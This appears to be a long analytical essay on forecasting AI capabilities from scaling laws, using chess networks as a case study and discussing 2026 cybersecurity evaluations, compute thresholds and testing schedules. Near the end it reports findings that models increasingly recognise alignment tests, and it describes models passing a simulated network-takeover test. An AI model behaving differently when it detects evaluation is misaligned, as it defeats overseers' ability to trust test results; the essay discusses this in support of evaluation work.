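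Forecasts fitted to one family of models can also fail on another. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025), Montgomery, Park and colleagues used versions of two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to fit a formula that predicts performance from computation and prompt length. Its predictions for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model were off by about 3 points or less on all three kinds of task. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, they were off by 26 points on common-sense questions.

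### Predicting the loss first

A second method uses two curves. The first predicts loss, often on the test's correct answers, from computation, and the second converts that loss into accuracy. The method is appealing because loss can improve steadily while accuracy stays flat. It needs the same kind of model family, plus enough models that score above chance to fit the second curve.

The weakness of two-step forecasts is that an error in the first step carries over into the second, much as a small error in a chess network's predicted accuracy per move becomes a large error in its predicted accuracy on whole puzzles. In the comparison by Krajewski and colleagues, the errors of two-step forecasts were about three times as large as those of direct forecasts.

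The relationship between loss and task performance also depends on which text is used to measure the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, both sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. Measuring loss on computer code instead made the C4 models seem much better. On a conversational question-answering test, changing the text used to measure loss even reversed which collection looked better.

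### Ability scores and loss thresholds

Developers who can't afford to train their own family of models can use other people's. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed a method that summarises the benchmark scores of many public models as a small number of underlying abilities, then uses S-shaped curves to relate those abilities to performance on particular tasks. The method requires no new training, but it needs a wide range of models that score above chance.

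*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) explains how comparisons between older and newer models can mislead. Newer models reach a given score with less computation, but their design may not be the only reason, because developers also adapted the training data more closely to the tests over the same years. A forecast that doesn't separate the two effects may fail for a model with a new design and training data that wasn't adapted to the tests.

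Another method measures scale by loss and looks for the loss at which an ability appears. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports such a threshold for four tests: exams and maths problems, each in English and Chinese. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all did no better than guessing on these tests until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

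On the exams, the probability that the models assigned to the right answer also stayed flat until then. Their Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but only towards 0.75. That is the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%, so the models were learning to guess with less confidence.

If loss falls with size as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is its lower limit and N₀ a constant, a threshold η converts into a required size:

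N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Converting the threshold η into a model size magnifies any error in η. In an invented example where L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.1, lowering η from 2.2 to 2.15 makes the required model almost three times as large.

The method also can't find a threshold that no model has crossed. Once someone has trained a model past it, others can estimate when their own models will reach it, but losses are comparable only between models with the same training text and tokenizer. Likewise, in chess, a loss for 32 value bins can't be compared with one for 128.

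### Fine-tuning a small model to reveal an ability

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the case where the other methods fail because every available model is still close to guessing. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to improve on a task at a higher loss, and therefore at a smaller scale, than models given only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, the improvement begins at an even smaller scale.

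They describe performance as flat down to some loss E and rising in a straight line after that:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B the level of guessing and A the slope. The starting point E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C,

with constants k, α and C. To make a forecast, they take copies of a small model saved at different stages of training and fine-tune each on different amounts of data. They fit the two formulas to the results, then set D to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt. The value of E at that point is the loss at which an ordinary model should start to succeed.

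The group used a 3-billion-parameter model to forecast the loss of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They then withheld more and more of the small model's later copies to see how early the forecast would still work. For the exam questions and maths problems, it worked with models that had used about a quarter of the necessary computation, but for common-sense questions and judgements of grammar, the models had to have used about half. One of the earlier forecasts for the maths problems failed, even though another made with less computation succeeded.

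An error of 0.1 in the predicted loss can mean a large error in the predicted model size. Snell and colleagues also applied their method to a set of difficult programming problems, of which Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16%. They predicted that performance would begin to improve once the loss fell by another 0.15, which they estimated would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, and probably between 250 and 500 billion. By the same conversion, a difference of 0.1 in the loss corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in parameters. Nobody could check the forecast because Meta released no larger Llama 2 model.

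Snell and colleagues forecast across only a fourfold increase in computation, compared with a thousandfold increase for the GPT-4 forecasts, but the GPT-4 forecasts were based on models that could already solve some of the test problems. Snell and colleagues also don't know why fine-tuning shifts the starting point. It may bring out an ability the model already has or speed up the learning of a new one.

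### How often forecasts succeed

Lourie, Hu and Cho reexamined published results for 46 language tasks and found only 18 (39%) on which performance followed a simple curve as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

That figure measures how often one kind of curve fits, which is slightly different from how often forecasts fail. A sudden rise lowers the figure even if a different formula could have predicted the rise. The figure also depends on the experiment. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second set of published results, where three of them showed a different trend. Results on a test of common-sense questions went from an up-and-down pattern to a clean curve. For a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend disappeared because the models in the second set were too similar in loss.

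The low success rate is compatible with the 2-point average error that Krajewski and colleagues at Apple found. They kept the training recipe fixed, chose twelve popular tests, excluded models that scored close to chance, and extrapolated by a factor of no more than 6.7. Forecasting works well under those conditions, but someone who picks a task at random and uses whatever models are available should expect to do much worse.

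A chess network 6.7 times the size of DeepMind's largest would have 1.8 billion parameters. Its rating should be between about 2410 and 2460, depending on which of the two slopes continues. A laboratory could reasonably make that forecast and test it, but could not reasonably do the same for the size needed to match Stockfish.

### Getting more information from each small model

More recent methods try to get a better signal from models too weak to solve a task. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case of the problem, in which a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 maths problems was noisy and tended to fall with more training, while larger models improved steadily.

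The researchers therefore had a much stronger model write out solutions and measured how much probability the small model gave to each token, giving more weight to tokens the strong model was sure of. This score improved smoothly. On six tests, it predicted the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters to within about 1.5 points on average. But this was not an independent test, because the researchers fitted the conversion from score to accuracy on results from those same large models at other stages of their training. In a fairer test, they fitted the conversion on one collection of training text and applied it to another with little error, but they tried only one new collection.

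*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 80 measures of how closely a model's probabilities follow an expert's solution. This resembles calculating the chance that a chess network plays every move of a puzzle's solution. A combination of these measures put 18 models in nearly the right order on difficult tests that the researchers had not used to choose it. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss and 0.33 for the score devised by Koh and colleagues.

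Patel and colleagues predicted each model's accuracy as well as the models' order. They used early stages of training to predict results after up to 18 times as much computation, with about half the error of existing methods.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict accuracy instead of using a formula. The network learned from the histories of 144 training runs, each with results on 66 tasks. Given the first fifth of a new run, it predicts the rest. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to the loss, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss.

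The learned method held up better on unfamiliar models, where the fitted curves missed by about four times as much as on familiar ones. It also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of results were only slightly too narrow, containing 77.6%. Because the network learns from many histories, it could in principle recognise the start of a break that other models have gone through. But Hu and colleagues predict how one model will develop as its training continues, and a larger model may develop differently.

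### Can small models reveal a threshold they have not reached?

König and colleagues state the basic objection to all of these methods: if a behaviour appears only above some scale, nobody can study it in models below that scale. They add that experiments on small models can never establish on their own that the results carry over to large ones. Establishing that requires training and testing a larger model.

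The objection is weaker than it seems, because a capability described as absent is usually absent only by a particular measure. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maths problems was not a useful predictor of larger models' performance, but the probabilities it assigned to good solutions were. On the exam questions, even the probability of the right answer stays flat in small models, as Snell and colleagues confirmed for the models they used. But they were able to predict the threshold from the results of fine-tuning those same models. So a flat curve, even on a continuous measure, doesn't prove that small models are no help in predicting what larger ones can do.

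Tests of smaller networks may not reveal a threshold. Small transformers learned a graph-search method that needs five layers to follow a path of 20 steps, so no amount of fine-tuning would let a four-layer network do it with that method. Results from four-layer networks, whatever the measure, would give no basis for predicting that a fifth layer would bring success. Researchers could still predict it by working out how the method operates. If look-ahead in chess requires a network of some minimum size, studying the mechanism inside the networks may be more useful than fitting curves to their scores.

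The published successes are also biased, because Snell and colleagues chose tasks that larger models were already known to perform. Their results therefore can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears or miss one that does.

Chess networks could be used to test whether small models predict what larger ones can do. DeepMind has released the parameters of its three main networks, so researchers would need to train only small ones with the same recipe. They could fine-tune these on varying numbers of mate-in-four and mate-in-five puzzles, forecast how well the 136- and 270-million-parameter networks solve such puzzles, and publish the forecasts before running the test. Repeating this for dozens of puzzle types would show how often the forecasts correctly predict an ability, miss one the larger networks have, or predict one they lack.

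## Whether the chess result carries over to general language models

Three steps lead from the DeepMind result to a warning about general AI models:

1. Strong chess without search needed sufficient scale.
2. Chess stands for tasks that require planning.
3. General models will therefore gain planning abilities at some larger scale, perhaps without warning.

Larger networks trained with DeepMind's recipe played better chess, but they improved gradually, so their ratings don't show that capabilities appear "without warning". That claim needs other evidence, such as the small transformers that either learned addition or failed at it completely.

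The second step is weaker because a good move can also come from recognising a pattern, even though *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* calls chess a landmark planning problem. Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish calculation, which explores concrete continuations, from planning, which sets longer-term goals that organise many moves. They classified 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that researchers had paid relatively little attention to explicit planning.

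DeepMind's largest network became very strong without being able to stick to a plan from one move to the next, which is a reason to doubt that the chess result carries over to general language models. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela's network, but only over a few moves and in puzzles they had selected for the purpose. Chess is a fair stand-in for short calculations in which the whole situation is visible and the rules never change, but a poor one for running a research project, which requires pursuing a goal for weeks with incomplete information.

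The third step assumes that whatever improved the chess networks also improves general models. Their training gives reasons to doubt that.

### One skill and a strong teacher

DeepMind trained its networks on the same skill it later tested, using Stockfish's evaluation of every move. A language model is trained to predict the next token in an enormous and varied body of text, and it learns most skills, including chess and arithmetic, only as far as they help with that prediction.

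The scale required for chess can't carry over from networks trained on chess to general language models. DeepMind also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model. Against bots on Lichess, the language model was rated 1755 and DeepMind's smallest main network, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2054. By the Elo formula, DeepMind's network should score about 85% against the language model, which is almost certainly far larger.

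The difference in training also affects how much surprise to expect. In the impact statement of their paper's first version, the DeepMind group argues that its method needs a strong oracle and is unlikely to produce a network much better than that oracle, so the potential for "substantial unknown capabilities" is "very limited". This is a good argument about chess, but it also means that the smooth chess results give no reassurance about systems that learn without an oracle, whose intended skills nobody has specified in advance. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

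This contrast has weakened, though, because developers now follow pretraining, the first stage of training, with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Language models are trained on such skills as directly as chess networks are trained on chess. But the grader only has to recognise correct answers, not find them, so it does not limit the model's skill the way an oracle does.

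### A language model that saw only game records

Chess-GPT falls between a chess network and a general language model. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models to predict the next character in written records of 16 million Lichess games. They received no rules or picture of the board. The smaller model had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger had 16 layers and 50 million. Both made legal moves more than 99% of the time. The smaller model won 46% of its games against Stockfish at its weakest setting, roughly 1300 Elo, and the larger won 64%.

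If we ignore draws, that is a gain of about 130 rating points from doubling the size, compared with 40 points between DeepMind's two largest networks. This shows that size can matter when a model learns chess by predicting text, though two sizes are too few to show how playing strength changes with size.

Karvonen also started games with 20 random moves. The larger model then won only 16.7% and the smaller one 15.7%, so doubling the size seemed to make almost no difference. This may be because random moves look like the play of weak players, and a model that predicts text will continue a weak game with weak moves. To test this, Karvonen found the direction in each model's internal numbers that separates strong players' games from weak players' games, and pushed the numbers toward strong play during the game. The larger model then won 43.2% and the smaller one 31.3%.

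Most of the larger model's advantage on scrambled boards was already there, but ordinary play didn't reveal it. DeepMind's action-value networks have no such gap between what they can do and what they are trained to do, because they are always trained to estimate how good a move is. In a language model, an ability that seems to appear at some size may only have become easier to bring out.

### General models at the board

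A language model's lower overall loss evidently doesn't guarantee better chess. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5% of DeepMind's puzzles when given the record of each game so far, in notation it would have seen in training. DeepMind left out the newer GPT-4 because an earlier tester had found that it struggled to finish a game without illegal moves. Yet GPT-4 is better at predicting text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts its loss on OpenAI's main test text at about 0.91, compared with 0.99 for GPT-3.5.

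*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. On each turn, a model could retrieve the current board or a list of legal moves, and then had to give its move in a fixed format. Reasoning models, which write out a train of thought before answering, won 45.4% of their games on average, compared with 0.7% for the other models.

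The scoring rule accounts for part of this apparent divide between models that can play chess and models that can't. The models without reasoning lost only 2.8% of their games by checkmate and 71.9% by breaking the instructions, for instance by repeatedly giving invalid moves. They drew most of the rest. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, which lasted 195 half-moves on average, just short of the limit of 200, so it could keep a game going but not finish it. Even the reasoning models played badly by human standards. The strongest one with a rating, OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort, reached about 758 on a scale tied to chess.com ratings.

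By October 2026, general models were playing much better. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested three of them at high reasoning effort against eight chess engines of different strengths. On a scale tied to Lichess ratings, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro was rated 2201, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 2071 and the smaller GPT-5.6-Luna 1822. With only 32 games each, the margin of error is at least 120 points either way, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

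The gap between 758 and 2201, which opened within a year, comes partly from the different rating scales, the higher reasoning effort and the different instructions. Those differences might account for several hundred points, but hardly for more than 1,400, so the improvement is real. Because the two sets of ratings have no model in common, we can't tell from them whether it came steadily or all at once.

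### Size, chess training and reasoning

Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Experiments that change mainly one thing are more informative. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model called C1 on explained puzzle solutions. Stockfish supplied the moves, and a general language model wrote the explanations as if it were finding the moves itself. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding C1 only for choosing Stockfish's move, and tested it on the first moves of 900 puzzles.

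| What changed | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, 25 to 50 million parameters | Chess-GPT | games won against weak Stockfish | 46% | 64% |
| Size, 4 to 8 billion parameters | C1 before reinforcement learning | puzzles | 40.9% | 42.2% |
| Chess training | 4-billion-parameter model that became C1 | puzzles | near 0% | 48.1% |
| Reasoning effort, low to medium | o4-mini | moves that match Stockfish's choice | 10.8% | 19.5% |
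| Chess network attached | 3-billion-parameter model | Elo rating | 514 | 1782 |

Chess training and reasoning made large differences to models whose size stayed the same, so a general model can go from hopeless to competent at chess without getting larger. Doubling the size helped Chess-GPT a good deal but C1 hardly at all. Size may still be important, since every model in the table with a published size is small by current standards, and a larger general model may get more out of its reasoning.

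Models that write longer answers don't always solve more chess puzzles. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 76.7% of the puzzles with about 12,200 tokens per answer, while GPT-5-chat, the version that answers quickly, solved 38.3% with 925. But Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only 7.2% with about 10,000 tokens, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 75.4% with 3,200. Long answers help only if the model can keep track of the board and judge the moves it considers.

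The last row of the table comes from Bhaskar and colleagues, who built a system called Queen by connecting a general language model to one of Leela's networks so that the model could use the network's internal numbers. Without this connection, an early version was rated 514, the same as C1, which had lost all 32 of its games. Seven further rounds of training raised Queen's rating from 1782 to 2697 with no change in the number of parameters. In each round, Queen analysed the positions after its best candidate moves, and the group trained it on the combined explanations. Its rating rose by 120 to 240 points in most rounds and fell in one.

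C1 solved almost half the puzzles but won none of its 32 games, which shows how narrow an ability from special training can be. Ethan Tang (2026) took special training further in *Generalization or Memorization?*. He trained KinGPT, a language model with only 25 million parameters, on 13.3 million puzzle positions, each paired with only the best move. On 300 mating puzzles, it found the right move in 81.7% of positions. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on games, puzzles and chess websites, found it in 27.9%. (Despite its name, ChessGPT is unrelated to Karvonen's model.) When Tang trained KinGPT on positions from engine games instead, it found the right move in 2.2% of positions and made a legal move only 28.3% of the time.

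Tang concludes that high puzzle scores largely reflect pattern-matching. KinGPT's success supports this conclusion, because its training matched the test so closely. Its failure after training on engine games is weaker evidence, because it may come mostly from a lack of data. That version trained on about 55,000 positions, less than 0.5% of the number in the puzzle set. DeepMind's networks also learned from ordinary games, though with a grade for every legal move, and the largest solves 95.4% of the puzzles it was tested on.

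Chess training also suggests how steady progress could plausibly become a sudden gain. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time, because the model gets no reward when all its attempts fail. Tang and colleagues think this is why earlier attempts to apply it to chess achieved so little. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each puzzle. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, the model can learn from only about one puzzle in 600, but at 5% it can learn from more than half of them. A modest improvement in pretraining could therefore make the next stage of training work for the first time. Researchers can anticipate this kind of threshold, however, if they measure very small success rates.

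### Loss and capability trends in 2026

The strongest candidate for an abrupt change in general models is in pretraining loss. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of its own code that it set aside for testing. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for the evaluation group METR. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

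All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this acceleration, because loss is continuous. But the horizontal axis is release date, not scale. If a company starts to spend much more on training, or introduces several better methods at once, its models' loss will fall faster per year even if it falls smoothly with computation. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to AI automating the work. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Both explanations would produce a break in the trend over time without a break in the trend against scale. Checking for a break against scale would require each model's training computation as well as its loss.

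The bend may also be partly due to how OpenAI measured the loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact, and mentions that the tokenizer changed between models. Thezvi doubts that Ord is right but notes that OpenAI had little text to test on.

Pachocki also writes that new capabilities appeared at particular levels of loss that nobody could have predicted. His main example is mathematics, where a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems one after another. He expects more such changes at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the recent pace, but roughly three to three and a half years at the pace of 2022 to 2025, so a forecast of the date depends almost entirely on which pace continues.

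His account of mathematics doesn't establish a threshold in loss. An open problem is either solved or not, so the first success could have followed many near misses, and successive models differed in their reinforcement learning as well as their pretraining. Loss also doesn't capture many gains in capability. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss, so OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

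The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results on many tests into one number, and it shows an acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates the change to the arrival of reasoning models. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A single straight line fitted those results best. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on tasks of this kind. If so, the acceleration reflects what developers chose to train models to do, and plotting scores against model size would not show that.

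An index has another weakness, which Elo ratings share to some degree. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the size of a step on the Epoch index depends on modelling assumptions, much as it does for IQ. So the way an index's makers space its scale can affect whether the curve bends. An average over many tests can also hide jumps on single tasks, as in the invented example of puzzle bands.

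### A test that no model was supposed to pass in 2026

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported such a jump on its hardest cybersecurity test, which measures whether a model can take over a simulated company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never passed, GPT-6 Astra passed in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed in all 12. With 95% confidence, 11 passes in 11 runs imply that GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is at least 76%. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass.

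The result overstates how suddenly the skill arrived. Success was all or nothing, so the score doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came. A setup error also gave the Astra models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on tasks of several levels of difficulty, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a less dramatic change:

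| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

If these were scores against fixed chess opponents, the gains on the first three levels would be about 410, 155 and 200 rating points. Those are large gains for a single model generation, so the progress wasn't just an artifact of the scoring rule. But GPT-5.6 Sol already had some of the skill, and GPT-6 Astra still failed every task at the top level.

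An earlier AISI test illustrates the same point when partial credit is counted. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, completed an average of 16 of the test's 32 steps and never finished. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which replaced it at the top of the ranking, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The ability went from absent to present when measured by complete runs, while the average number of steps completed grew by a little over a third.

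None of these comparisons isolates scale. OpenAI's models differ in pretraining and probably in later training. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI describes as another checkpoint of the same model, finished the earlier test in 6 of 10 attempts and passed a second test that no model had passed before. More training may have been enough to produce these gains. The AISI results are evidence that general models can cross a practically important threshold between one release and the next, but not that this happens at a critical size.

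### Thresholds based on computation or loss

A compute threshold applies a rule to any model trained with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. This is very useful because developers know the number before training starts. But if capability rises smoothly with computation, no particular number marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. The threshold can only identify models that deserve a closer look, and it works well for that as long as everyone trains in roughly the same way.

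The chess results show how quickly that condition can fail. C1 went from solving almost no puzzles to solving nearly half after training on about 80,000 of them, which took very little computation compared with pretraining. Raising the reasoning effort of o4-mini cut its share of serious blunders from 11.2% to 4.2% of moves without any further training. The first change would barely count toward a limit on training computation, and the second would not count at all. Better methods cause a similar problem over time. If training becomes three times as efficient, a model just under the limit will be as capable as one that used to need three times the permitted computation. The limit therefore has to come down as methods improve, or it will allow increasingly capable models.

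Pachocki proposes limits based partly on loss instead. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Loss at least accounts for more efficient pretraining, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that it can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But Kaplan points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, and Pachocki acknowledges that companies use different test texts and that reasoning improves a model without lowering its loss.

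A limit on loss or computation is best used to decide when to test a model, since neither quantity can replace the tests. Wherever the limit is set, the rule should also cover later changes to a model that has already passed below it, including training it further for a specific skill or letting it reason for longer.

### How often to test

Evaluators have some good reasons to rely on trends. Playing strength grew steadily in DeepMind's main chess networks and in Hex, and forecasts over short distances have often been accurate when the training recipe stayed the same. Good tests also take a long time to build. AISI spent five months on the one that GPT-6 Astra passed. An evaluator who trusted the trend could save the hardest tests for models that come near the level of concern.

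AISI did follow a trend. It measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own, based on how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next models outpaced that too. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* adds that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump, and an evaluator has to choose a testing schedule before knowing which.

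The two estimates lead to quite different testing schedules. An evaluator who wants to retest whenever the length of task that models can handle has grown by half would test about every 4.7 months if the doubling time is 8 months. If the doubling time is 4.7 months, the evaluator would need to test about every 2.7 months. Someone who had fixed the schedule in November 2025 would have been testing too rarely by February. The pace may increase further if AI speeds up AI research. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) cites a METR report that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast this year on certain tasks, and that the use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

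Preparation took five months, but repeating an existing test costs little. At a median of $168 a run, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000. On balance, the case for testing at short intervals is stronger. Trends are useful for deciding which tests to build next, but AISI had to revise its trend within three months, so that trend is a poor reason to skip a test.

Language models should be retested after a new checkpoint, a change in training or an increase in reasoning, as well as on a schedule. A new checkpoint of Mythos Preview passed a test that the earlier one hadn't, and chess models improved greatly with more reasoning or a different kind of training. Ideally, each test would cover several levels of reasoning effort, since a result at low effort may be a poor guide to what a user could get at high effort. Tests before release can also reveal abilities that trends didn't predict.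 Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical" on its own scale of cybersecurity risk, one level above the "High" rating it had given GPT-5.6 Sol.

More frequent tests won't help if models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. METR's *Notes* summarise an experiment by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor in which recent models were increasingly able to distinguish tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities, often because the setting looked fake. A chess network has no comparable way to tell a test from a game.

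Evaluators should also decide in advance which partial result will trigger precautions, because if they wait for the first complete success, they will learn of an ability only once a model has it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing half of the 32 steps in AISI's earlier test, no model had yet finished it. A rule that required precautions at 16 steps would have taken effect before any model finished the test.
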